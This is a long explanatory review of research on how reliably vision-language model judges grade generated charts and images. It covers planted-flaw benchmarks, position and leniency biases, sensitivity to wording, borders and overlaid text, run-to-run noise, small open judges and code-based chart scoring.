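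Judges can miss more errors when the reference is nearly identical to the picture being graded. In the main test, the reference was the original picture, and the graded picture was a copy in which the image model had changed one detail. Khan and colleagues then replaced the reference with a new correct picture for the same request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses fell from 22% to 16% and Qwen's from 28% to 17%. Comparing a chart with an almost perfect copy is the harder version of this task. However, part of the gain may not reflect better error detection, because a judge might also give fewer perfect scores to correct pictures that look different from the reference.

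More reasoning had mixed effects. When judges gave single scores to written answers, they missed fewer errors with a larger reasoning budget. For pictures, the medium setting worked best and the high setting worst. In comparisons, more reasoning generally made the results worse for both text and pictures. Khan and colleagues could not see the models' reasoning, so they could only speculate about the cause.

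Judges sometimes mention an error in their written reasons but fail to lower the score. To measure this, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the Gemini 3.1 Pro judge's reasons for any mention of an error. This recovered some of the misses in single-answer scoring and fewer in comparisons, but the overall gain was small. In most of the missed cases the judge had not mentioned the error at all, so reading the reasons more closely cannot fix the problem.

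FOCUS draws on general image benchmarks, so its results apply only loosely to charts. Checking a bar chart does not require physics, for example. But the judges had trouble with spelling, colour, position and the number of objects even in ordinary scenes, and all of these matter in charts too.

### Pairs of charts with one flaw

*ChartJudgeBench*, from September 2026, tests charts directly. Wu and colleagues took 809 working chart programs and had Gemini-3-Pro add one flaw at a time, which produced 5,180 pairs, each with a good chart and a flawed one. Five experts removed ambiguous pairs and any with more than one defect, leaving 1,003.

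Gemini-3-Pro was instructed to add realistic flaws. It cut off data by setting the top of the vertical axis slightly below the highest value, and it dropped a data series by replacing the values with blanks but leaving the name in the legend. Other flaws included a legend placed over the lines, several nearly identical shades of blue, and a chart squashed in one direction.

Wu and colleagues tested 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on both orders of each pair (guessing would score 25%).

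| Flaw | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 98.3% | 89.7% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 49.2% |
| Line and marker style | 98.9% | 79.5% | 55.7% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| Aspect ratio | 89.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 59.3% | 28.9% |
| Axis cuts off data | 92.9% | 79.4% | 57.5% | 51.8% | 27.7% |
| Missing data series | 98.8% | 82.9% | 65.2% | 59.2% | 38.6% |
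| Badly placed legend, title or panel | 90.9% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| Overlapping text | 96.2% | 77.1% | 63.7% | 57.3% | 36.3% |
| All flaws | 95.0% | 79.7% | 68.9% | 53.6% | 35.3% |

The hardest flaw for the average model was a serious one, an axis that hides the tallest bars. Three-dimensional charts were the hardest chart type, and even Gemini-3-Pro scored only 79% on them.

Many of the open models chose a chart by its position. DeepSeek-VL picked the first chart in 99.9% of cases, while ThinkLite-VL-7B and LLaVA-Critic-R1 strongly favoured the second. Stronger models also did this when the difference between the charts was hard to see. Position accounts for 35% of GPT-5.2's errors and 33% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. A judge can split its choices evenly between positions and still be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first chart 49.9% of the time but got only 53.6% of the pairs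 right in both orders.

Some judges scored low partly because the software could not extract a verdict from their replies and counted those replies as errors. This happened with 62% of replies from MiMo-VL-RL, an open model that reasons at length, often because it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before giving an answer. It scored 27.7% with its reasoning on and 41.4% with it off. The software also failed to extract a verdict from about 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies. A higher token limit or a stricter reply format could fix such failures, so the scores understate how well these models read charts.

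Gemini-3-Pro's lead also calls for some caution, because the same model inserted the flaws. In FOCUS, too, the judge with the fewest misses in most comparisons came from the model family that had made the errors. A model may recognise flaws more easily when it or a related model created them. Wu and colleagues have some separate evidence in Gemini's favour. They tested five judges as sources of feedback for METAL, a system that redraws charts and then revises them, on 100 charts from an earlier benchmark. Feedback from Gemini-3-Pro raised the average score by 7.3 points, compared with 2.2 for GPT-5.2, while feedback from LLaVA-Critic-R1 lowered it by 1.4.

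Ten computer science undergraduates judged the flawed chart to be worse, as expected, on only 65% of the pairs with a style flaw and 67% of those with a colour flaw. They could also answer that both charts were good or both bad. Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fatigue and overlooked details. They may be right, but if a third of readers don't mind a thin line or a dull colour, a judge that penalises it is applying the benchmark designers' preferences as much as finding an error.

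### Accepting or rejecting a single chart

The other part of *ChartJudgeBench* resembles everyday grading more closely. It has 315 copies of existing charts and 335 edited charts, and the judge must accept or reject each one. Models produced the copies, so most of the faults in them are natural. Five experts supplied the labels. About half of the charts in each set deserve acceptance.

| Judge | Correct copies accepted | Faulty copies accepted | Correct edits accepted | Faulty edits accepted |
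|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 93.6% | 42.1% | 95.1% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.7% | 16.3% | 90.7% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.1% | 43.9% | 87.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.5% | 18.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 98.1% | 90.6% | 77.3% | 67.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 have almost the same overall accuracy on copies, 75.6% and 74.3%, but Gemini-3-Pro accepts two in five of the faulty charts, while GPT-5.2 rejects more than a third of the good ones. GPT-5.2 is the better choice for discarding bad charts when there are plenty to spare, though Gemini-3-Pro might be better when every rejected chart costs money.

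The judge that got 95% of the pairs right did much worse on single copies. In a pair, one chart is known to be better, so the judge only has to find the difference. With a single copy, it has to check every value, label and colour against the original, then decide whether any differences are bad enough to reject the copy.

The published failures show how a grader can approve a chart after an incomplete check. Gemini-3-Pro accepted one edit because the legend had moved to the top left corner as requested, although it now covered a bar and some labels. Seed1.6-VL, a ByteDance model from 2025, reported that all values and trends in a copied line chart matched the original, but one line had six points instead of five. GPT-5.2 did catch a similar overlap in another edit, between the axis label and a title that had been moved below the chart.

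### What a reported pass rate means

Suppose a developer uses the judge to measure how often a system draws correct charts, and 20 of the system's 100 charts are correct. At the two rates for copies, Gemini-3-Pro would pass 18.7 of the correct charts (20 × 0.936) and 33.7 of the faulty ones (80 × 0.421). The developer would measure a pass rate of 52% when the true rate is 20%, and only 36% of the passed charts would be correct.

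Writing p for the true share of correct charts, the reported pass rate is

0.936p + 0.421(1 − p) = 0.421 + 0.515p

A system that never drew a correct chart would still get 42%. If the system improved from 20% correct to 40%, the reported rate would rise only from 52% to 63%, about half of the real gain. The better of two systems still gets the higher rate, provided that the judge has the same error rates for both. A developer who knows those error rates can calculate the true share of correct charts from the reported rate, but has to measure the error rates on the kind of chart in question.

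GPT-5.2 would do better on the same 100 charts. It would pass 12.9 of the correct ones and 13.0 of the faulty ones, so the reported rate would be 26%. Half of the charts it passed would be correct, but it would also reject seven correct charts.

A true rate of 20% is higher than the models of late 2025 achieved. Wu and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 charts that GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seed1.6-VL had tried to copy or edit. Only 27 (13.5%) were correct, 159 had visible errors and 14 did not render. Today's models probably do better, which would make the judge's verdicts more useful. If 80% of the charts were correct, Gemini-3-Pro would pass 83%, close to the true rate, and 90% of the charts it passed would be correct.

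The false acceptance rate comes from 159 charts, so its 95% margin of error is about eight points either way. In the 20% case, the share of passed charts that are correct could therefore be from 32% to 40%.

### Why some judges are so lenient

Several of the most lenient open judges were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. LLaVA-Critic-R1, which was trained this way from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepted 72% of edited charts, compared with 49% for the original model. On copies, its false acceptance rate was 91%, compared with 67% for the original.

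With reasoning switched off, reinforcement learning raised MiMo-VL's acceptance rate from 60% to 79% for correct edits and from 26% to 45% for faulty ones. Both rates rose by 19 points, so the model had become more likely to accept any edit, but no better or worse at distinguishing correct edits from faulty ones.

The effect is less general than Wu and colleagues' summary suggests. With reasoning switched on, the reinforcement-learning version of MiMo-VL was slightly stricter than its predecessor, accepting 28% of the faulty copies rather than 33%. With reasoning off, both versions rejected nearly every copy, good or bad, so slightly more leniency was an improvement. Two families of small models are also weak evidence for a claim about a training method in general.

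Capable models judged more strictly after seeing four worked examples. Gemini-3-Pro accepted 16% of the faulty edits instead of 36%, and GPT-5.2 accepted 18% instead of 30%. LLaVA-Critic-R1 did not change. Wu and colleagues report this comparison only for faulty edits, so the models may also have begun to reject more correct ones. The researchers also took a majority vote over as many as nine runs, which helped GPT-5.2 on edits and Gemini-3-Pro on copies but did little for most open models.

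### Taking the picture away

A judge can also pick the right answer without relying on the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested this in April 2026 by removing the image. Its six judges compared two written answers to a question about an image, and the answer that people preferred counted as right. On the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, GPT-4o (2024) was right on 66.5% of the pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%. Two of the other four judges did slightly better without the image. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the image raised each judge's score by between 1.9 and 4.0 points.

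The study attributes this to a preference for informative answers, meaning those that add facts, context or explanation to a minimal reply. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, but the name is not visible in the photograph. One answer says this, while the other invents a name and says it appears on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the picture did not show the name.

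To measure the preference, the researchers had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the picture and pick the more informative one. People had preferred that answer in 68% of the pairs, and in those pairs GPT-4o, when judging with the picture, agreed with them 85.3% of the time. In the other 32%, where people had preferred the less informative answer, it agreed with them only 26.3% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Always picking the more informative answer would have scored 68% overall, slightly more than GPT-4o scored as a judge.

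GPT-4o supplied both the informativeness labels and the verdicts, which may exaggerate its bias. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a gap of 41 points with the same labels. Length explains only part of the effect, because GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points on pairs of similar length, down from 59.

A remedy called BIRCH recovered some of the loss. The judge first corrects both answers against the picture and merges them into one truthful version, then compares the original answers with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and from 26.3% to 45.3% on the misleading pairs. The extra step roughly doubled the time per pair in a test with one open model.

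Something similar may happen with charts. In one pair from *ChartJudgeBench*, the judge favoured the chart with more explicit labels and overlooked that the labels overlapped. Nobody has measured how common this error is.

### Does a judge that loses little ignore the picture?

A judge may be using the picture even if its accuracy is similar without it. If removing the picture turned 20 right verdicts wrong and 20 wrong verdicts right, 40 verdicts would change but accuracy would stay the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, therefore tracked individual verdicts for nine judges of written reasoning about charts and other images. Blanking the picture changed the verdicts of the four commercial judges on 77% of the items, while substituting an unrelated picture changed them on 57%. A judge that relied on the picture's content should react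 at least as strongly to a wrong picture as to a missing one, so part of the reaction to blanking is to the absence of any picture.

Their main test inserts a false visual claim into a piece of reasoning, for example that the tallest bar is blue when it is another colour. A judge that uses the picture should score the true version higher than the false one. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they tested in August 2026, did so 87% of the time on average over four sets of questions. The rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing if the judge never gives the two versions equal scores.

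Khanbayov and Kurban also edited the picture so that the false claim became true, and checked whether the judge's verdict changed to match. Judges do worse on this second test, which can make one look blind when it isn't. On one set of 22 map questions, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the true version every time, but its verdict never changed when the map was edited. The scores it gave fell from an average of 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10, but rarely far enough to cross the pass mark. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that the edited pictures alone are not enough evidence to call a judge blind.

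Judges can detect an error and still give more weight to well-written text. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges in October 2026 on 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 96 of the questions wrongly and 84 correctly. The judges were shown each answer either alone or with a supporting explanation.

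| Answers rejected | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with explanation | Correct, alone | Correct, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4% | 29.7% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

On average, an ordinary explanation made the judges reject fewer answers, both wrong and correct. As with MiMo-VL, they became more likely to accept an answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, too little to reveal the problem. On the chart questions, the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 44% to 36%. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations. On a separate set of questions, a red box around the object named in the answer reduced rejections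 further.

The newest of the 14 judges are not all better. GPT-5.6 Luna benefited from explanations on these questions, but it accepted 72% of the wrong answers when shown them alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest of the commercial models, and explanations had little effect on it. Khanbayov and Kurban, like Cai and colleagues, studied written answers, and neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026. The results therefore give only a rough idea of how those models would grade a generated chart.

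The choice of errors has a large effect on the result. Cai and colleagues also planted wrong answers to 70 easy questions, and the judges rejected 84% of them when shown them alone, twice the rate for GPT-5.4 mini's own wrong answers. Natural mistakes tend to occur on hard questions, where the judge is likely to struggle too. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI assistance to visually impaired people, relies mainly on planted failures and warns that natural ones may be subtler and more entangled. A judge's score on planted errors is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well it catches natural ones.

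## Changing only the presentation or the wording

FOCUS used harmless changes only as a control for the planted errors. Other researchers have made them the main test, for example by changing the border round a picture or the wording of the prompt. This test needs no human labels, because it compares the grader's judgements of the same artefact before and after the change.

### Boxes, borders and text on a picture

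Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, ran the first systematic test of this kind on generated images. Their benchmark, FRAME, has 500 instruction-image pairs, divided equally between people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, such as one for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. DALL-E 3 then generated the images from altered instructions, for instance with four flamingos in a rainforest, so that some images would match the original instruction much better than others. Human annotators rated the match from 1 to 5, averaging 2.57.

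Eight judge models scored each picture from 0 to 5, before and after a change. Four were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and four were open models, all since superseded. The main changes were adjusting brightness and contrast, adding a black border, adding hand-drawn boxes round the objects, and laying text over the image. The text was "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction.

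| Change | Judge | Pictures | Average before | Average after | Rise in points | Rise in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | GPT-4o | Indoor | 1.14 | 2.05 | 0.91 | 80% |
| Boxes | GPT-4o | Animals | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.52 | 78% |
| Boxes | GPT-4.1 | Indoor | 1.78 | 2.01 | 0.23 | 13% |
| Whole instruction | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Animals | 0.83 | 1.74 | 0.91 | 110% |
| Whole instruction | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Animals | 3.17 | 4.56 | 1.39 | 44% |
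| Whole instruction | GPT-4.1 | Animals | 1.17 | 1.24 | 0.07 | 6% |

GPT-4.1's average score moved by less than 10% in 29 of the 33 combinations of change and picture type. The very large percentage changes for other judges are partly due to their low starting scores. LLaVA-OneVision gained the most points of any judge in the study, but its percentage rise looks modest because it started at 3.17.

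Writing the instruction on the picture was the most reliable way to raise scores, and it raised the average for all eight judges in all five categories. A similar effect would be hard to detect in charts, because a good chart title often repeats the words of the request.

Hwang and colleagues treat every rise as an error, but the boxes may have helped GPT-4o find objects it had overlooked. People gave the indoor scenes an average of 2.48, so the boxes moved GPT-4o's average towards the human one. This comparison is rough because the two scales start at different points. They also do not report how closely any judge's scores followed the human scores.

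Many of the smaller effects could be chance. For brightness, the researchers tried 16 settings for each judge and category and reported the most damaging one. They did the same with seven border widths and five text positions. They don't report scoring the unchanged pictures a second time, which would have shown how much an average varies between runs. If a judge's score for one picture varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an average over 100 pictures has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the highest of 16 such averages will be about 0.07 too high even if brightness has no effect. GPT-4.1's reported gains from brightness were between 0 and 0.08.

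Two of the changes, the boxes and a beauty filter on the pictures of people, involved no such search. The large effect of the boxes on GPT-4o is therefore more credible than most of the other effects. The beauty filter raised the average for four judges and lowered it for four.

Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes did little to stop a black border from raising its scores. With this warning in the prompt, scores for unaltered pictures fell from 1.36 to 1.27, but the border still raised scores by 10%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first left the border's effect almost the same in points (0.14 without reasoning, 0.13 with it). The effect fell from 10.4% to 7.4% in percentage terms, mainly because reasoning raised all the scores.

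The effect also appeared in pairwise comparison. Hwang and colleagues generated a second picture for every prompt and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set won more often than the second only when its pictures had the instruction written on them.

### A test of newer judges

The closest successor to FRAME tests judges of written answers about images. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 judges score answers from 1 to 10, then altered the image in ways that kept its meaning, or wrote the question or its keywords on it. They measured stability as

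1 − |change in score| / largest possible change

An answer that first scored 8 can fall by 7 points or rise by 2, so its largest possible change is 7. For that answer, a stability of 0.889 corresponds to an average change of about 0.8 points. The measure doesn't include the direction of the change, so unlike FRAME it can't show whether the alterations raised scores.

Lee and colleagues also replaced the image with an unrelated one, which should make the score drop sharply. The last column below gives the average drop as a share of the largest possible drop.

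| Judge | Stability, altered image | Stability, text on image | Fall with unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.842 | 0.903 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.887 | 0.904 | 0.160 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.277 |

GPT-4.1 mini was about as stable as Gemini 3 Pro when the image was altered, but it also hardly reacted when the image had nothing to do with the answer. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence of a good judge. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than the other models in the table on the two kinds of test combined.

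### Resolution, fonts and colours in charts

Nobody seems to have run such a test on judges of generated charts. It would need some care, because a chart's font size and colours are part of its quality. But the grading software sets the resolution and cropping of the image it sends to the judge, and neither should affect the verdict.

In *ChartAB* (2025), most vision-language models identified the size of a chart's text correctly less than 20% of the time, and most did no better on the font family. Their colour estimates had a median error of more than 50 in RGB space, equivalent to being off by about 29 out of 255 on each of red, green and blue. Such a model might ignore a change of font, but it would also judge poorly whether the labels are too small.

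*Losing the Plot* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet answered questions about charts much less accurately when the image was corrupted or partly covered. The models invented values, misread trends and confused one item with another. A judge that receives a blurred or badly cropped chart could make the same mistakes and attribute them to the chart.

The most direct test of rendering settings is in *Revitalizing Medical Time Series with Vision-Informed Retrieval* (2026), which plots medical signals as images and classifies them using CLIP, a model that turns pictures into numerical summaries. Accuracy dropped sharply at 5 dots per inch but was much steadier from 50 to 200. An unsuitable line width also reduced accuracy, while colouring the lines made little difference. CLIP is much simpler than a current judge, so the exact limits may not apply to judges. A developer can avoid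 most of the problem by rendering every chart at the same moderate resolution and checking that the smallest labels are still legible if the image is shrunk before it reaches the judge.

### Separating wording from noise

A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt and the artefact stay the same. Counting how often verdicts change after a rewording therefore mixes the effect of the wording with noise. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate them by also issuing each prompt twice in identical words:

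effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement with itself

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It repeated its rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, but 79.2% of the time when the prompt was reworded.

*JudgeSense* covers 25 judges and 880 items, each with two phrasings. In one pair, the judge must decide whether a statement is "factually correct" under one phrasing and "accurate" under the other. All the judges read only text, but the method would work equally well with images. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token.

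| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Truth of a statement | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Better of two replies | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss of less than 2 points as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first results. Models from the same company often share weaknesses, so the analysis treats companies rather than individual models as independent evidence. On that basis, the loss is clearly greater than 2 points only for coherence and truth.

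Most of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were also by a single point, which matters mainly for items near a pass mark.

Subtracting the noise has a drawback, because a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. Suppose a judge passes an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two runs with the same wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² or q² + (1 − q)². Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

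−(p − q)²

If a steady judge always passes an item under one wording and always fails it under the other, agreement on that item falls by 100 points. If this happens on 40% of items and the rest don't change, the average loss is 40 points. A noisy judge whose chance of passing each item drops from 70% to 30% also changes its pass rate by 40 points, but its agreement falls by only 16 points (0.4²).

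A judge that gives inconsistent answers to the same wording can appear unaffected by a change of wording. In one test of DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence, the judge agreed with itself 63.0% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 62.8% of the time when it changed, an apparent loss of only 0.2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task where self-agreement was below 90%.

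The software that runs a judge can create this noise. The researchers reran Haiku inside an agent harness (a program that manages a model's work) that gave it the items in batches of 50. Its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of wording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. To learn how stable a judge is, a developer should test it in the system that will do the grading.

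Among the judges with usable results on coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points of agreement and Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. Size did not reliably predict performance, since Qwen3-32B did no better overall than Qwen3-14B. The study includes no OpenAI models. No independent reviewer checked that the paired prompts mean the same thing, so some of the lost agreement could be a reasonable response to a real difference in meaning.

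The evidence on how wording affects vision-language models comes from question answering, not judging. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 kinds of prompt on ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found differences in accuracy of up to 15%. On one benchmark, the open models' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points between runs, so noise can't explain the larger differences. But some of the prompts were far from equivalent. In one, the researchers told the model to act as a careless student who often misreads the question.

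### Repeating the same comparison

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the noise in repeated verdicts, again with judges of text. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers 50 times. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge picks the first answer 40 times, the second 8 times and a tie twice, the flip rate is 20%.

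The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had a rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. One question reached 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also choose a tie.

These flip rates probably overstate how random the judges are. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% without any randomness. The pairs were also deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judges should flip less often when comparing a clearly broken chart with a good one.

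Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining variation comes from the provider's hardware and how the provider batches requests.

Changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, with 20 trials per prompt in each case. This test lacked the control used in *JudgeSense*. Some of those majorities would presumably also have changed in another 20 trials of the same prompt, especially where the judge's verdicts were almost evenly split.

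Single scores were also noisy. About 45% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated scorings of the same answer, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. The two answers' scores differed by at most 0.36 points on average, so scoring each answer once would be of very little help in telling which was better.

A majority vote over several runs helps most when the judge clearly favours one answer. If it chooses that answer 80% of the time and runs are independent, a vote of three gives the same answer 90% of the time and a vote of eleven 99%. If it chooses the answer only 55% of the time, a vote of eleven raises this to just 63%. In Yagubyan's data, one trial matched the 50-trial majority 87% of the time, and matching it 95% of the time took 11 trials. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching even 90% took 15 trials.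 However, extra runs cannot correct a consistent bias.

The stronger image judges in *MM-JudgeBias* were much steadier between runs. The variance between runs was 4% of the variance between items for Claude Opus 4.5, 6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Repeated runs would therefore help a small judge more than a strong one.

### Small judges of answers about charts

A company that can't send its charts to an outside provider may want to run a small open model as the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) had 13 such models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, judge written answers and captions about charts. They compared the verdicts with those of GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B.

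The agreement figures in the table below are for pairwise comparisons of answers to open-ended chart questions. Position bias is the share of verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped, and length bias measures how far wrong choices tended towards longer answers. Laskar and colleagues calculated the two biases only for judges that usually produced readable verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement | Correct format | Position bias | Length bias |
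|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 79.5% | 99.7% | 39.6% | 76.4% |
| XGen-MM (3.8B) | 71.6% | 97.6% | 79.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.9% | 98.6% | 35.8% | 21.5% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 64.5% | 95.9% | 35.9% | 24.5% |
| Idefics-9B | 20.3% | 35.0% | – | – |
| ChartGemma-3B | 0% | 0% | – | – |

ChartGemma scored zero because it never replied in the required format and the software counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. Its chart-specific training did not include instructions for judging.

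The agreement figures for judges with strong position bias look too high. If XGen-MM changed its verdict on 79% of pairs when the answers were swapped, it was wrong in at least one order for each of those pairs. Its agreement with the reference over both orders could therefore be at most 21% + 79%/2, or about 60%. Its agreement of 72% must depend on the order in which the answers appeared. The *ChartJudgeBench* results showed the same weakness in judges of generated charts.

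LLaVA-Critic-7B came closest to the reference verdicts but did badly on another test with 400 charts. In that test, two answers had similar content, but only one followed the instructions on format, length and structure. LLaVA-Critic-7B picked that one 45.5% of the time, compared with 87% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 93.5% for mPLUG-Owl3-7B. Matching the reference verdicts is also an imperfect goal. When two people rated 100 answers from 1 to 5, their ratings differed from GPT-4o's by 0.93 points on average and from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81.

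In a second study, *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) asked for verdicts on factual correctness and informativeness in one prompt instead of two. Most of the judges did much worse with the combined prompt.

| Judge | Agreement, separate prompts | Agreement, one prompt | Correct format, separate prompts | Correct format, one prompt |
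|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 76.8% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 64.6% | 17.6% | 94.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 40.6% | 97.8% | 75.0% |
| XGen-MM (3.8B) | 66.9% | 44.1% | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (3.8B) | 47.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 92.3% |

LLaVA-Critic-7B's collapse is entirely a formatting failure, so it doesn't show how well the model could judge two criteria at once. The 70-billion-parameter version also had trouble with the combined prompt.

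Format does not explain everything, though. Unreadable replies would have lowered agreement on both factual correctness and informativeness, but Qwen2-VL-7B's agreement fell from 60% to 10% on correctness and only from 73% to 71% on informativeness. XGen-MM showed the same pattern, falling from 57% to 20% on correctness and from 77% to 68% on informativeness. The larger drop in correctness is a problem for chart grading, where correctness is usually the most important criterion. The much larger judges in FOCUS caught more errors when their prompts named several criteria, so the problem may be limited to small models, or to models trained on only one criterion at a time.

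In the same study, Laskar and colleagues tried to improve a small judge, Qwen2-VL-2B, by fine-tuning it on verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro. In pairwise comparisons, the resulting model, ChartJudge-2B, agreed with the reference judges 62% of the time on chart questions, up from 54% before training, and 65% of the time on captions describing how a chart is built, up from 27%. A version trained on two-criteria prompts reached 47% on the combined prompt, compared with 22% for the original model.

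The training also made some things worse. The average of the position and length biases rose from 63.5% to 79.5%, and the error in single scores on chart questions grew from 1.0 to 1.3 points. On captions of molecular images, which the training did not cover, agreement with GPT-4o fell from 80% to 50%. A developer who trains a small judge on one kind of artefact would need to retest it before using it on another.

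## Charts graded by both a model and code

Code that inspects a chart avoids the instability of model judges, but it can be consistently wrong because it checks only the properties its author thought to include. Some benchmarks grade the same charts with both code and a judge, and their results help show which faults each method misses.

### How code scores a copy

*ChartMimic* (Yang, Shi et al., 2024) introduced a scoring method for copied charts that later projects have reused. Its benchmark has 4,800 tasks, each with a human-written Matplotlib program that draws the correct chart. The model under test receives a picture of a chart and writes a program to redraw it. In half of the tasks, it also receives new data to plot in the same style.

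The scoring code runs both programs. Beforehand, it replaces some of Matplotlib's functions with versions that record each call and then pass it on to the original function. This produces four lists for each chart:

- **Text:** every string that Matplotlib draws, including the title, the labels and the numbers on the axes.
- **Layout:** the number of rows and columns of panels, and the position of each panel in that grid.
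- **Type:** the plotting functions that the program called, such as the one that draws bars.
- **Colour:** the colours of the bars, lines and other shapes that those functions produced.

The code then compares the copy's lists with the original's. Precision is the share of the copy's items that match the original, and recall is the share of the original's items that the copy reproduces. The F1 score combines them:

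F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Yang and colleagues first required colours to match exactly, so even a slight difference in shade scored zero. They then switched to CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look, and converted its result to a similarity between 0 and 1 so that colours could earn partial credit. The code score is the average of the four F1 scores, and a program that crashes gets zero.

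A newer benchmark, Chart2Code, reads the figure object, where Matplotlib stores everything it is about to draw, after the program has finished. In *From Charts to Code*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this object to score eight properties: colour, grid lines, layout, legend, visual settings, data, text and chart type. They report that this is faster and more accurate than recording function calls. *VisEval* instead reads a saved SVG file and compares the plotted values with a stored answer to the request.

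Pixel metrics compare the two pictures directly, without using the program. The simplest is mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels in the same place in the two pictures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, then averages over the whole picture.

### One wrong label and one wrong colour

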